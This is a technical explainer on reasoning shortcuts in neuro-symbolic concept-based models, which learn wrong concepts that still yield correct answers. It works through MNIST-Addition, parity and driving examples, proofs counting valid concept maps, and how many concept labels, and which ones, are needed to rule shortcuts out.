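# Concept Supervision against Reasoning Shortcuts in Neuro-Symbolic Models

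## How a neuro-symbolic model can be right with the wrong concepts

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which follows explicit rules. A common design makes predictions in two steps. First, a neural network called the concept extractor maps raw input, such as an image, to concepts. Concepts are discrete properties that a person can read, such as "this digit is a 4" or "there is a pedestrian on the road". Fixed logical rules, called the knowledge, then derive the final answer from those concepts. The design appeals to engineers in areas like driving and medicine because the rules constrain the answers and a person can trace an answer back to named concepts.

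That tracing is useful only if the concepts mean what their names suggest, and ordinary training does not ensure this. The training data usually consists of inputs and task labels (the correct final answers). Concept labels, which state the true value of a concept in an input, are expensive to collect and mostly absent. So the extractor can learn to assign wrong concepts that still lead to the right answer every time. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The most direct remedy is concept supervision, in which people annotate some of the concepts and training rewards the extractor for matching the annotations. The practical questions are how many annotations this takes, which concepts to annotate, and how much damage wrong annotations do.

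### Adding two handwritten digits

The standard test problem is MNIST-Addition, which uses images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The input is a pair of images, the concepts are the two digits, and the task label is their sum. For each image, the extractor outputs a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The knowledge is a single rule, $y = c_1 + c_2$. A training example for a 4 and a 5 contains the two images and their sum, 9, but no label for either digit.

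The rule still lets the sum train the extractor. The probability that the model gives to the answer 9 is the total probability of all digit pairs that add up to 9:

$$p(9 \mid x) = p(0,9 \mid x) + p(1,8 \mid x) + \dots + p(9,0 \mid x)$$

Training pushes this total towards 1, whichever of the ten pairs the probability comes from. An extractor that is certain of (3, 6) therefore gets the same score as one that is certain of (4, 5).

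*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set with only two examples: a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. The extractor processes each image separately and is meant to map it to the digit it shows. But it could instead map images of 2 to 4, 3 to 1, 4 to 3 and 5 to 6. Both sums would still be correct, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, even though all four digits are wrong.

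Accuracy on the sums is already perfect, so it cannot reveal the error. The training loss is also at its minimum, so there is no gradient to change the extractor. The model would also get every sum right on a test set drawn from the same two pairs, no matter how many new photographs of a 4 beside a 5 it included.

Marconato and colleagues rule out every wrong mapping by adding two new digit pairs to the toy set: two 5s with the sum 10, and a 5 and a 3 with the sum 8. Two identical digits that add up to 10 must both be 5. The 4 then follows from the sum 9, the 3 from the sum 8 and the 2 from the sum 5.

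The same argument covers the complete benchmark, which contains all 100 digit pairs. Two zeros sum to 0, so the extractor must map both to 0, and every other digit then follows from its sum with a zero. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) describes full MNIST-Addition as provably free of reasoning shortcuts. This holds only for an extractor that processes each image separately. A network that processes both images together can swap the left and right digits in its output and still get every sum right.

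Models do learn such shortcuts in practice. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained three types of model on all 100 digit pairs and kept only runs that fitted the task labels almost perfectly, 30 for each type. With extractors that processed both images jointly, 96.7%, 82.9% and 100% of the models had learned a shortcut. Using a factorised extractor, in which each predicted digit depends only on its own image, reduced the share to zero for all three types, which more data could not have done.

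### Pedestrians, red lights and an ambulance

Mistaking a 4 for a 3 in an addition task does little harm, so both papers by Marconato and co-authors also use a driving example. A car must decide whether to stop or go based on three yes-or-no concepts in a dashcam image: red light, green light and pedestrian. It must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light.

An extractor that reports a red light whenever a pedestrian appears still makes the car stop correctly, because a red light also means stop. The car's decisions match those of a correct model in every situation that the three concepts can describe. Training on all combinations of lights and pedestrians would not correct the error. Using a separate network for each concept would not help here either if each network could still see the whole scene. The rule itself is symmetric, since swapping the terms in "pedestrian or red light" does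 not change its meaning.

The problem appears when someone reuses the extractor. Suppose an engineer installs it in an autonomous ambulance and adds a rule that the vehicle may cross red lights in an emergency. During an emergency, a pedestrian steps onto the road. The extractor detects a red light and no pedestrian, the new rule permits crossing, and the ambulance drives on. The rules are correct and the reasoning is valid. The only mistake is in the concept, which was already wrong during the months of correct stops.

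Shortcuts can also produce false explanations, as when a car stops for a pedestrian but gives "red light" as the reason. They weaken formal verification too. A proof that the car always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is true gives little assurance about actual pedestrians if the concept does not track them. However, Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts are harmless when the only goal is accurate, rule-abiding answers on familiar data. Concept labels help with reuse and explanation, so a team that needs neither may have no reason to pay for them.

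### What counts as a shortcut

The formal definition comes from the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues. Write $x$ for the input, $g$ for its true concepts, $c$ for the predicted concepts, $y$ for the task label and $K$ for the knowledge. The extractor, with parameters $\theta$, defines a probability distribution $p_\theta(C \mid X)$ over concepts. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the average log-probability that the whole model gives to the correct task labels in the training data. The extractor has learned a reasoning shortcut if

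$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \max_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}(\theta') \quad \text{and} \quad p_\theta(C \mid X) \neq p^*(G \mid X)$$

where $p^*(G \mid X)$ is the true distribution of concepts. In words, the model is a training optimum and its concepts differ from the true ones. The requirement of optimality separates shortcuts from ordinary mistakes. A badly trained network has wrong concepts too, but longer training or more examples can improve it. A shortcut is already as good as the training objective can recognise. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses essentially the same definition.

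For proofs it is easier to leave images out and look only at what happens to the concepts. Call one joint assignment of true values to all concepts a configuration, such as (4, 5) in the addition task. Let $\alpha$ be a map from true configurations to predicted ones, and let $\beta$ be the function that applies the rules. The map is valid if

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$$

for every configuration $g$ in the training data. The intended map leaves each configuration as it is, and every other valid map is a shortcut. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, work with the same idea as a constraint satisfaction problem: the training sums become equations, and the question is whether they have more than one solution.

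Moving from probabilities to maps requires assuming that the input determines its true concepts and that those concepts determine the task label. Adding clean digits satisfies both assumptions. A dashcam image too dark to show whether anyone is standing at the kerb violates the first.

The maps above are deterministic, but a trained network can also split its probability between concepts, for instance evenly between "pedestrian" and "red light". For models that use probabilistic logic, Marconato and colleagues proved that under the two assumptions every such non-deterministic optimum is a mixture of deterministic ones. Removing all deterministic shortcuts therefore also removes the non-deterministic ones, which is why much of the theory is about counting deterministic maps.

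To find a shortcut in a trained model, researchers compare its concepts with the true ones, most often by concept F1. For a single concept class, the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions of the class that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases the model finds). Concept F1 averages this score over the classes. The toy shortcut above gets every sum right but has a concept F1 of zero. In a real training run, Marconato and colleagues trained one type of model on the sums of a handful of digit pairs, and it reached an F1 of 99.5% on the sums and 0.0% on the digits.

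The 2023 paper gives a rule of thumb that a concept F1 below 95% typically indicates a shortcut. The threshold comes from inspecting the models' confusion matrices on the paper's own digit tasks, so it is only a guide for similar problems. Computing concept F1 requires concept labels for the test data, even if training used none. Without them, one can train several models and check whether their concepts disagree. Disagreement among models that all fit the task labels reveals a shortcut, but agreement does not rule one out.

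### Three ways to connect the network to the rules

Most experiments on the subject use one or more of three model families.

- DeepProbLog is a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic, and it computes the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of all concept combinations that lead to it, as in the equation for the sum 9 above. The rules remain active after training, so an answer that contradicts them has probability zero.
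- Semantic Loss is a penalty during training, and it grows as the extractor puts more probability on concepts that are inconsistent with the task label under the rules. A neural layer predicts the answer directly, and the rules play no part once training is over.
- Logic Tensor Networks translate the rules into fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, and train the extractor to raise the degree to which its concepts satisfy the rules. To make a prediction, they take the most probable concepts and choose the answer that fits the rules best.

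These differences affect how training proceeds and where it tends to end up, but not which deterministic shortcuts exist. Marconato and colleagues show that once an extractor puts all its probability on one concept combination, a valid map is optimal for all three families. Switching from one family to another may make a given shortcut more or less likely, but it cannot eliminate a task's shortcuts.

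### Adding concept labels to the loss

Concept supervision changes the objective itself. Let $I$ be the set of concepts that carry an annotation in a given example. For that example, training now maximises

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x; K) + \sum_{i \in I} \log p_\theta(C_i = g_i \mid x)$$

The left-hand term rewards the correct task label. The sum adds the log-probability that the extractor gives to the true value of each annotated concept. The loss to minimise is the negative of the whole expression. If an example has no annotations, the sum is empty and only the task label counts. Other terms that can be added to the objective, such as image reconstruction or concept entropy, need no concept labels.

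If we annotate only the 4 in the first pair of the toy set, the shortcut is no longer an optimum, because it gives the value 4 a probability of zero for that image and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The extractor has to map the 4 to 4. Since the sum is 9, it also has to map the 5 to 5, although nobody annotated the 5. This annotation doesn't constrain the second pair, where the extractor can still map 3 to 1 and 2 to 4. Annotating either the 3 or the 2 fixes that pair as well. The rules therefore reduce the number of annotations needed, by an amount that depends on which images are annotated.

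Whether concept annotations rule out shortcuts also depends on the extractor. A network flexible enough to treat each combination of concepts separately can match the annotations on the combinations it was shown and still get the others wrong. Marconato and colleagues note that, in the worst case, ruling out all shortcuts requires annotating every possible combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

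### Three meanings of "one label"

Results about the number of labels are hard to compare because researchers count in different units. The 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues counts fully annotated configurations in its formulas. One such label states that the extractor handles a whole combination correctly, for instance that inputs with a 4 on the left and a 5 on the right map to (4, 5). The supervision loss works with something smaller, one annotated concept in one example: the left image of this particular pair is a 4. Takemura and colleagues use a pin. With $\varphi$ for the learned map from the network's outputs to concept values and $\varphi^*$ for the intended one, a pin on output $n$ is the constraint

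$$\varphi(n) = \varphi^*(n)$$

This fixes the output for the digit 4 to the value 4 once and for all, in every image.

Fully annotating the version of MNIST-Addition in the 2023 paper means labeling 84,000 images, two for each of its 42,000 training pairs.

| Unit | What one label fixes | Labels for full annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | All concepts in one combination of true values | 100 |
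| Annotated concept | One concept in one training example | 84,000 |
| Pin | One output of the extractor, for all inputs | 10 |

These units do not convert into one another at a fixed rate. The configuration (4, 5) amounts to two pins for an extractor that treats each image separately, but for a network that processes both images jointly, it fixes only that combination. In the full version of the driving task, 21 yes-or-no concepts describe each scene, so annotating one scene completely takes 21 concept labels. A proof that two pins are enough also does not mean that two annotated images are enough, because a pin assumes that the network generalises from one handwritten 4 to all the others, which it still has to learn to do.

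## Proofs that count how many labels are needed

Given only a task label, the extractor can choose any concept combination that leads to it. Counting these choices gives the number of valid maps, and repeating the count with some concept labels added shows how many labels are needed to leave only the intended map. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives formulas for both counts.

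### From the rules to a number

They start their count with an unrestricted extractor, which can treat each configuration as a separate case, and noise-free training data that contains every configuration. They chose these generous conditions because shortcuts exist even under them.

Let $S_y$ be the set of configurations from which the rules derive the task label $y$. For the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match, $S_0$ contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), and $S_1$ contains (0, 1) and (1, 0). A valid map must send each configuration to one with the same task label. It can send (0, 0) to itself or to (1, 1), but not to (0, 1). This is the only condition, so a valid map may send two configurations to the same one.

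Each configuration in $S_y$ therefore has $|S_y|$ possible destinations, where $|S_y|$ is the size of the set. As there are $|S_y|$ configurations with this choice, there are $|S_y|^{|S_y|}$ ways to map the whole set. Multiplying over all task labels gives the number of valid maps:

$$\prod_{y} |S_y|^{|S_y|}$$

For the XOR of two bits, this count is $2^2 \times 2^2 = 16$, so there are 15 shortcuts besides the intended map. One flips both bits in every configuration. Another maps (1, 1) to (0, 0) and (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves the other two configurations unchanged. An extractor with this second shortcut always outputs 0 as the first bit and the XOR as the second.

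The product equals one only if every task label comes from exactly one configuration, which is rare in practice. Otherwise it grows very quickly. For an extractor that reads both images together, the formula gives about $4.7 \times 10^{78}$ valid maps on the complete MNIST-Addition task. For the driving task with 21 concepts, the count in the longer 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues is more than $10^{900}$. These numbers show how many wrong end points exist, but they do not give the probability that training reaches one, which also depends on the network and the optimiser.

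### What an annotated configuration removes

Suppose annotators label every concept in $\nu_y$ of the configurations in $S_y$. Each annotated configuration now has only one permitted destination, namely itself. The others keep all their choices, and the count becomes

$$\prod_{y} |S_y|^{|S_y| - \nu_y}$$

Each annotated configuration thus divides the count by $|S_y|$. The exponent falls but the base stays the same, because the model can still confuse an unannotated configuration with an annotated one.

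A reconstruction term removes this kind of confusion. A second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the input from the predicted concepts, and training penalises its errors. If the extractor gives two configurations the same concepts, the decoder cannot know which input to rebuild. Perfect reconstruction therefore requires a different destination for each configuration. The first configuration in $S_y$ can choose among $|S_y|$ places, the next among $|S_y| - 1$, and so on. With annotations as well, the number of valid maps is

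$$\prod_{y} (|S_y| - \nu_y)!$$

### Three bits and their parity

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the formulas with the parity of three bits, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The even configurations are (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The odd ones are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Each task label has four configurations behind it, so the number of valid maps is

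$$4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$$

Putting different numbers of annotations into the formulas gives the following counts.

| Annotated configurations | Valid maps | Valid maps with perfect reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65,536 | 576 |
| 2 (one even, one odd) | 4,096 | 36 |
| 4 (two even, two odd) | 256 | 4 |
| 6 (three even, three odd) | 16 | 1 |
| 7 (four even, three odd) | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

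Without reconstruction, all eight configurations need a label. If only (1, 1, 1) is unlabeled, the extractor can still map it to any of the four odd configurations, three of which are wrong.

With reconstruction, six annotations suffice if three go to each task label, because the fourth configuration in each set then has only one free place. Splitting the six into four even and two odd would leave two valid maps, because the other two odd configurations could still be swapped.

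More generally, perfect reconstruction saves one annotation for each task label that several configurations can produce. In the parity task, it saves two of eight annotations. On MNIST-Addition with a joint extractor, it reduces the number of digit pairs that need annotation from 98 to 81, since the sums 0 and 18 each have only one pair and need no annotation with or without perfect reconstruction.

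Even this modest saving depends on conditions that are hard to meet with images. An image has a style, such as the slant of the handwriting, so the decoder needs style variables as well as concepts. In the longer 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues have to assume that the network separates style from concepts. If the style variables also carried the identity of the digit, the decoder could rebuild the image from them even if the concepts were wrong. The paper adds that good reconstruction is hard to achieve for complex inputs.

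The short paper by Marconato and colleagues includes a small experiment on parity. One network predicted concepts from the true bits, and another rebuilt the bits from those concepts. Without concept labels, the model found an optimal solution with wrong concepts, both with and without the reconstruction term. This confirms that such shortcuts occur in training. But the experiment did not vary the number of concept labels, so only the proof supports the requirement of eight or six annotations.

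### Linear in configurations, exponential in concepts

The short paper concludes that the amount of concept supervision required "grows linearly with the number of possible concept combinations". It therefore grows exponentially with the number of concepts, since $k$ yes-or-no concepts have $2^k$ combinations and each additional concept doubles the number of annotations. The parity of 10 bits requires 1,024 annotated combinations, and the parity of 20 bits requires more than a million. Reconstruction reduces each of these numbers by two.

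The conclusion applies when the extractor can treat every configuration as a separate case and the labels must rule out every possible shortcut. A network that generalises from some configurations to others could need far fewer labels. Marconato and colleagues expected targeted annotation and restrictions on the extractor to help, but left both to future work. Takemura and colleagues have since proved that logarithmically many targeted labels can suffice in favourable cases.

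### Labels on some concepts in some configurations

Annotators can label only part of a configuration, for example by marking pedestrians in a thousand driving scenes and ignoring the traffic lights. The longer 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues covers such cases with two results that hold for any kind of extractor.

Theorem 2 of that paper deals with the task labels. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of maps that the extractor can represent and let $\text{supp}(G)$ be the set of configurations in the training data. The number of valid maps is

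$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for all } g \in \text{supp}(G)\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the formula counts the maps that give the correct task label everywhere in the training data. With an unrestricted extractor and complete data, it reduces to the product above. If one of the eight parity configurations is missing from the data, the extractor can map it to any of the eight instead of only four, and the count doubles to 131,072.

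Proposition 5 deals with the concept labels. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of annotated configurations and $I$ the set of concepts that annotators label in them. The number of maps that agree with the annotations is

$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\{\alpha_i(g) = g_i \text{ for all } g \in \mathcal{S} \text{ and } i \in I\}$$

Here $\alpha_i(g)$ is the value that the map predicts for concept $i$. This count ignores the task labels, so it would accept a map that gets every annotated concept right and every final answer wrong. To use both kinds of supervision, we keep only the maps that meet both conditions, which means multiplying the two indicators inside the sum:

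$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\{\text{task labels correct}\} \cdot \mathbb{1}\{\text{concept labels correct}\}$$

The paper's appendix does this for fully annotated configurations and arrives at the same exponent, $|S_y| - \nu_y$.

Parity again shows why combining concept labels with task labels matters, although the paper does not work out this case. Suppose annotators label the first two bits in all eight configurations but never the third. The concept labels alone leave $2^8 = 256$ maps, because the third predicted bit can be 0 or 1 in each configuration. The task labels alone leave 65,536. Together they leave one, since two bits and the parity determine the third bit. Sixteen concept labels therefore rule out every wrong map, as a full annotation of 24 would. This extractor needs at least 16, because the task labels leave four possible outputs for each configuration and one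 bit label can at best halve that number.

Annotating every concept in every configuration leaves only the intended map, even without task labels, but Marconato and colleagues say this is often impractical. *Right for the Right Reasons* obtains the same number of optima with fewer labels for extractors that compare each input with a prototype for each concept value. This result adds an assumption to the two behind Theorem 2, and the saving in labels depends on that assumption holding.

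### A separate network for each bit

So far, each predicted bit could depend on all three true bits. A factorised extractor allows fewer maps because each predicted bit depends only on its own true bit. Marconato and colleagues report that the count then has no compact general formula and suggest using software to compute it. For parity with a separate network for each bit, the count is short enough to do by hand. The calculation below is not from their paper.

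There are four maps from one bit to one bit: keep the bit, flip it, always return 0, or always return 1. Mapping each of three bits separately gives $4^3 = 64$ candidate maps. A network that always returns the same value cannot be part of a valid map. Changing its input bit changes the true parity but not the predicted parity, so the model must get one of the two cases wrong.

Each network must therefore keep or flip its bit. Each flip reverses the parity of the prediction, so the valid maps are those with an even number of flips. The four valid maps flip no bits, bits 1 and 2, bits 1 and 3, or bits 2 and 3.

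Annotating the first bit in a single configuration shows that its network keeps the bit. This leaves two maps, in which the other two networks either both keep their bits or both flip them. Annotating the second bit rules out the flips, and the task labels then determine that the third network keeps its bit. Two annotated bits are enough, compared with sixteen for the joint extractor, and both can come from the same configuration.

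The advantage grows with the number of bits. Separate networks for $k$ bits have $2^{k-1}$ valid maps, and labeling $k-1$ of the bits leaves only one. The number of shortcuts still grows exponentially with the number of concepts, but the number of labels needed grows only linearly, because one label now determines how a network maps its bit in every configuration.

Some rules need no concept labels once the extractor is factorised. Two examples are addition on the complete set of digit pairs and the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". If neither is present, the car may go, so both predictions must be 0. If only a pedestrian is present, the car must stop, and the pedestrian prediction must be 1. The same holds for the red light.

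This is consistent with the driving shortcut described earlier. A pedestrian and a red light can appear in the same image, so using a separate network for each concept does not by itself make the extractor factorised.

### One network for all the bits

When the inputs are of the same kind, designers often use one network for all of them. The extractor then applies the same bit-to-bit map to all three bits, so it cannot flip two and keep the third. Flipping all three would reverse the parity. The only valid map is therefore the intended one, and the task needs no concept labels.

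In their appendix, Marconato and colleagues show that two configurations are enough to prove this. Let $\alpha$ be the shared map. Two equal bits cancel under XOR, so the predicted parity of (0, 0, 0) is $\alpha(0)$, which must equal the task label 0. In (0, 0, 1), the two $\alpha(0)$ terms cancel and leave $\alpha(1)$, which must equal the task label 1. Training on only the four even configurations would not be enough, because $\alpha(1)$ would occur only in pairs and cancel, so the network could map every bit to 0.

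This detail affects how to read the paper's parity experiment. As in their addition experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained three types of model on the complete data and kept 30 nearly optimal runs of each. Every run without factorisation learned a shortcut, and none with factorisation did. The paper's general definition of factorisation allows a different map for each concept, but its equations for this task use the same $\alpha$ for all three bits. The model, described as a linear layer with one weight and one bias, also fits a shared network. The 0% shortcut rate is thus evidence for sharing, since the same data would have permitted three shortcuts with three separate networks.

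Sharing does not always remove every shortcut either. With two bits, a shared network can flip both and still get every XOR right. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) identifies this double flip as the only shortcut for factorised architectures on the two-bit task. Annotating one bit removes it, and the same holds for any even number of bits.

The table compares the three designs and gives the smallest number of labels that leaves only the intended map for each. A label here means one annotated bit in one configuration. The entries for 10 bits and for separate networks are calculations from the arguments above, not published results.

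| Extractor | Valid maps, 3 bits | Labels, 3 bits | Valid maps, 10 bits | Labels, 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all bits together | 65,536 | 16 | $512^{1024}$ | 9,216 |
| Separate network for each bit | 4 | 2 | 512 | 9 |
| One network for all bits | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

For the same rule and the same data, the number of concept labels needed on 10 bits ranges from one to more than nine thousand, depending on the extractor. A claim about how many labels a task needs is therefore incomplete without a description of the extractor.

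### What the proofs assume

All of these counts require the input to determine its true concepts, a condition the papers call invertibility. If a smudged bit could be a 0 or a 1, the correct prediction is a probability, which no map between configurations can express. Two such images may look the same but have different true values, so even accurate concept labels train the extractor toward opposite values. Theorem 2 and Proposition 5 both fail in this case.

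Theorem 2 also requires that each configuration has exactly one task label. If drivers in identical situations sometimes stop and sometimes go, the sets $S_y$ overlap and the product formula no longer applies. Marconato and colleagues prove that some optimal extractors may then spread their probability over several concept combinations without being mixtures of valid maps. These may be the only optima, so a count of one would no longer show the concepts are safe. Proposition 5 does not use this assumption, and full concept annotation would still work. The counting software in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) relies on both invertibility and deterministic task labels.

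*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an introduction to the subject by Marconato and colleagues, names a further condition, extremality, for concluding that a model with no deterministic shortcuts has no shortcuts at all. Under this condition, if the extractor divides its probability between two concept combinations that lead to different answers, the model must be less certain of its answer than it would be with the better of the two alone. Hedging between them therefore cannot help. DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss meet this condition, as do Logic Tensor Networks with suitable fuzzy operators.

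Wrong concept labels don't change the counting formula, but they can change which map remains valid. Suppose the extractor has a separate network for each bit, and an annotator labels the first bit wrongly and the second correctly. The first network must then flip its bit, and the second must keep its bit. To get the parity right, the third network must also flip its bit. One valid map remains, as the formula predicts, but it is a shortcut that gets even the unannotated third bit wrong. Other annotation errors contradict the task labels. If an annotator records (0, 0, 0) as (0, 0, 1), no extractor that reads all bits together can satisfy both the concept labels and the parity.

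The proofs describe exact optima, whereas real training stops near one or gets stuck elsewhere. If only one valid map remains, every perfect solution has the right concepts, but the optimiser may not find one. On MNIST-EvenOdd, an addition task with few digit pairs, labels for two digits were not enough in training, though in principle they should have been.

For shared networks there is a guarantee that tolerates small errors. Wang and colleagues proved it in 2023, and the introduction by Marconato and colleagues reviews it. The rule must give different answers for inputs that repeat different values, as three-bit parity does for (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). If a share $r$ of the final answers is wrong, the share of wrong concepts is then at most of the order of

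$$r^{1/k}$$

where $k$ is the number of inputs that the network reads for each answer. With three inputs and an error of 0.1% on the final answers, this permits a concept error of around 10%, up to a constant factor. The bound is loose for parity, where a single misread bit already changes the answer. When a rule does not meet the condition, as with the XOR of two bits, a shared network can have every answer right and every concept wrong.

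## Proofs about which concepts to label

One label can determine both digits of a pair with a known sum. A second label on that pair would then add nothing, but a label on a different pair could still remove a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues turn this observation into a general method for choosing labels. They count labels in pins, so every label in this section holds for all inputs.

### Rules as constraints on a mapping

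As before, $\varphi$ maps the network's outputs to concept values, and $\varphi^*$ is the intended mapping. Let $N$ be the set of outputs, with one for each kind of input the network can distinguish, such as $n_4$ for images of a 4. Let $S$ be the set of concept values and $r$ its size.

The rules and the training data together supply a set of constraints $C$, such as $\varphi(n_4) + \varphi(n_5) = 9$. With $\Phi_C$ for the set of valid mappings, which includes the intended one, the number of shortcuts is

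$$k = |\Phi_C| - 1$$

To find out where labels can help, we also need the disagreement set. It contains every output to which at least two valid mappings give different values:

$$\Delta_C = \{n \in N : \varphi(n) \neq \varphi'(n) \text{ for some } \varphi, \varphi' \in \Phi_C\}$$

Takemura and colleagues mostly consider one-to-one mappings, in which each output has its own value and no value is left over. This rules out shortcuts that read two different digits as the same one. Ordinary training does not rule them out, so the restriction is an extra assumption about the extractor, much like the assumption of perfect reconstruction in the counts above.

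Assuming that the mapping is one-to-one can change which concepts need labels. MNIST-Half is an addition task with the digits 0 to 4 and four training sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The intended mapping is the only one-to-one mapping that fits all four sums. Takemura and colleagues show in an appendix that two shortcuts also fit if different digits may map to the same value. One maps the digits 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 to 0, 1, 3, 2, 3, and the other maps them to 0, 1, 4, 1, 2.

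### Four outputs and two sums

The main example of the paper has four outputs, the values 0 to 3, and two constraints:

$$\varphi(n_0) + \varphi(n_3) = 3, \qquad \varphi(n_1) + \varphi(n_2) = 3$$

The intended mapping is (0, 1, 2, 3), where the numbers are the values of $n_0$, $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ in that order. To count the one-to-one alternatives, choose a value for $n_0$. There are four options, and each determines $n_3$. The two remaining values always sum to 3, so $n_1$ and $n_2$ can take them in either order. That gives 4 × 2 = 8 valid mappings:

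- (0, 1, 2, 3) and (0, 2, 1, 3)
- (1, 0, 3, 2) and (1, 3, 0, 2)
- (2, 0, 3, 1) and (2, 3, 0, 1)
- (3, 1, 2, 0) and (3, 2, 1, 0)

Seven of these are shortcuts. If an annotator labels $n_0$ as 0, only the two mappings in the top row remain. Labeling $n_1$ as 1 then removes (0, 2, 1, 3) and leaves only the intended mapping, so two labels are enough.

Starting with $n_1$ works equally well, since labeling it 1 leaves two mappings, (0, 1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2, 0). The paper's introduction gives four for this label, but the list above and the paper's appendix both give two. Four would be correct if outputs could share values, although there would then be 16 mappings before labeling instead of 8.

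After the label on $n_0$, a label on $n_3$ would rule out neither survivor, because both already give $n_3$ the value 3. Labelling both $n_0$ and $n_3$ would therefore still leave a shortcut.

### How few labels can be enough

The paper's second theorem gives a lower and an upper bound on the number of labels. The learner may choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, and the annotator always answers with the true value. To identify the intended mapping among $k + 1$ candidates, the learner needs at least

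$$\lceil \log_r (k+1) \rceil$$

labels, where the brackets mean rounding up, and never more than $|\Delta_C|$.

The lower bound comes from counting the possible sequences of answers. Each question has at most $r$ answers, so $q$ questions have at most $r^q$ different sequences of answers. If two candidates produce the same sequence, the learner asks the same questions in both cases and cannot tell them apart. There must therefore be at least as many sequences as candidates, so $r^q \geq k + 1$, and taking logarithms gives $q \geq \log_r(k + 1)$. In the four-output example, $\log_4 8 = 1.5$, which rounds up to the two labels used above.

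The upper bound follows from labeling every output in the disagreement set. Any valid mapping that fits these labels agrees with the intended one on all of these outputs. It also agrees everywhere else, because valid mappings differ only in the disagreement set, so it must be the intended mapping.

One-to-one mappings allow a small improvement that the paper does not mention. Once all but one of the outputs in the disagreement set have labels, only one value is left for the last output. At most $|\Delta_C| - 1$ labels are therefore necessary, or nine for ten digits, even without any rules. This limits the practical benefit of the logarithmic bound on a digit task, where the number of labels needed ranges only from one in the best case to nine in the worst.

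The theorem states its lower bound for "any learner", but the proof supports it only for a learner that must be guaranteed to identify the intended mapping, whichever candidate it is. In some cases, fewer labels are enough. For example, suppose there are three outputs, the values 0, 1 and 2, and a single rule: if $n_0$ has the value 0, then $n_1$ has the value 1. Of the six one-to-one mappings, the rule excludes only (0, 2, 1). With five candidates and three values, the lower bound is two labels. But if (0, 1, 2) is the intended mapping, a single label of 0 on $n_0$ identifies it.

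A person who knows the intended mapping can pick $n_0$ immediately. A learner who has to ask might start with $n_1$, learn that it is 1, and still have to distinguish (0, 1, 2) from (2, 1, 0). The theory of teaching studies the first situation. *Teaching dimension, VC dimension and critical sets for Latin squares* (Hatami and Qian, 2016) uses the term teaching set for a set of entries that identifies one solution among all those the rules permit.

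Their subject is the Latin square, an $n \times n$ grid in which every row and column contains each of $n$ symbols once. Some squares have a teaching set of about a quarter of their entries, such as 4 of the 16 entries in a 4 × 4 square. But for some large squares, every teaching set contains nearly all the entries. The rules are the same in both cases, so the number of labels needed can depend heavily on which solution is the true one.

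### Asking where the candidates disagree

The bounds do not tell the learner which output to ask about. For this, Takemura and colleagues propose uncertainty sampling. The learner keeps a list of the valid mappings that are still possible and repeats four steps until only one is left:

1. For each output, count the different values that the remaining mappings give it.
2. Choose the output with the highest count.
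3. Ask the annotator for its true value.
4. Delete every mapping that gives it another value.

In the four-output example, all outputs start with a count of four, so the learner can choose any of them. After a label on $n_0$, the counts are 1, 2, 2 and 1. The learner therefore requests a label on $n_1$ or $n_2$, and needs no more labels after that.

If the list starts with all valid mappings, this rule needs at most

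$$\min(k, |\Delta_C|)$$

labels. As long as at least two mappings remain, they disagree on some output, so the chosen output has at least two possible values. Only one of these is true, and the answer removes at least one shortcut. There are $k$ shortcuts to remove, which gives the first limit. The learner also never asks about the same output twice, because all remaining mappings agree on it after the first answer. It only asks about outputs in the disagreement set, which gives the second limit.

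The same argument shows that a label removes shortcuts exactly when its output is in the current disagreement set. If the remaining valid mappings disagree on the output, at least one of them differs from the intended mapping there, and the label removes it. If they all agree, the annotator can only confirm the value they share, so the label removes no mapping and is wasted.

When outputs may share values in MNIST-Half, the disagreement set contains the digits 2, 3 and 4. One label for any of these digits removes both shortcuts. Labels for 0 and 1 remove neither, however many there are, because the sums already determine those digits. If labels are spread evenly over the five digits, two fifths of them go to 0 and 1, where they may still help the network learn to read handwriting.

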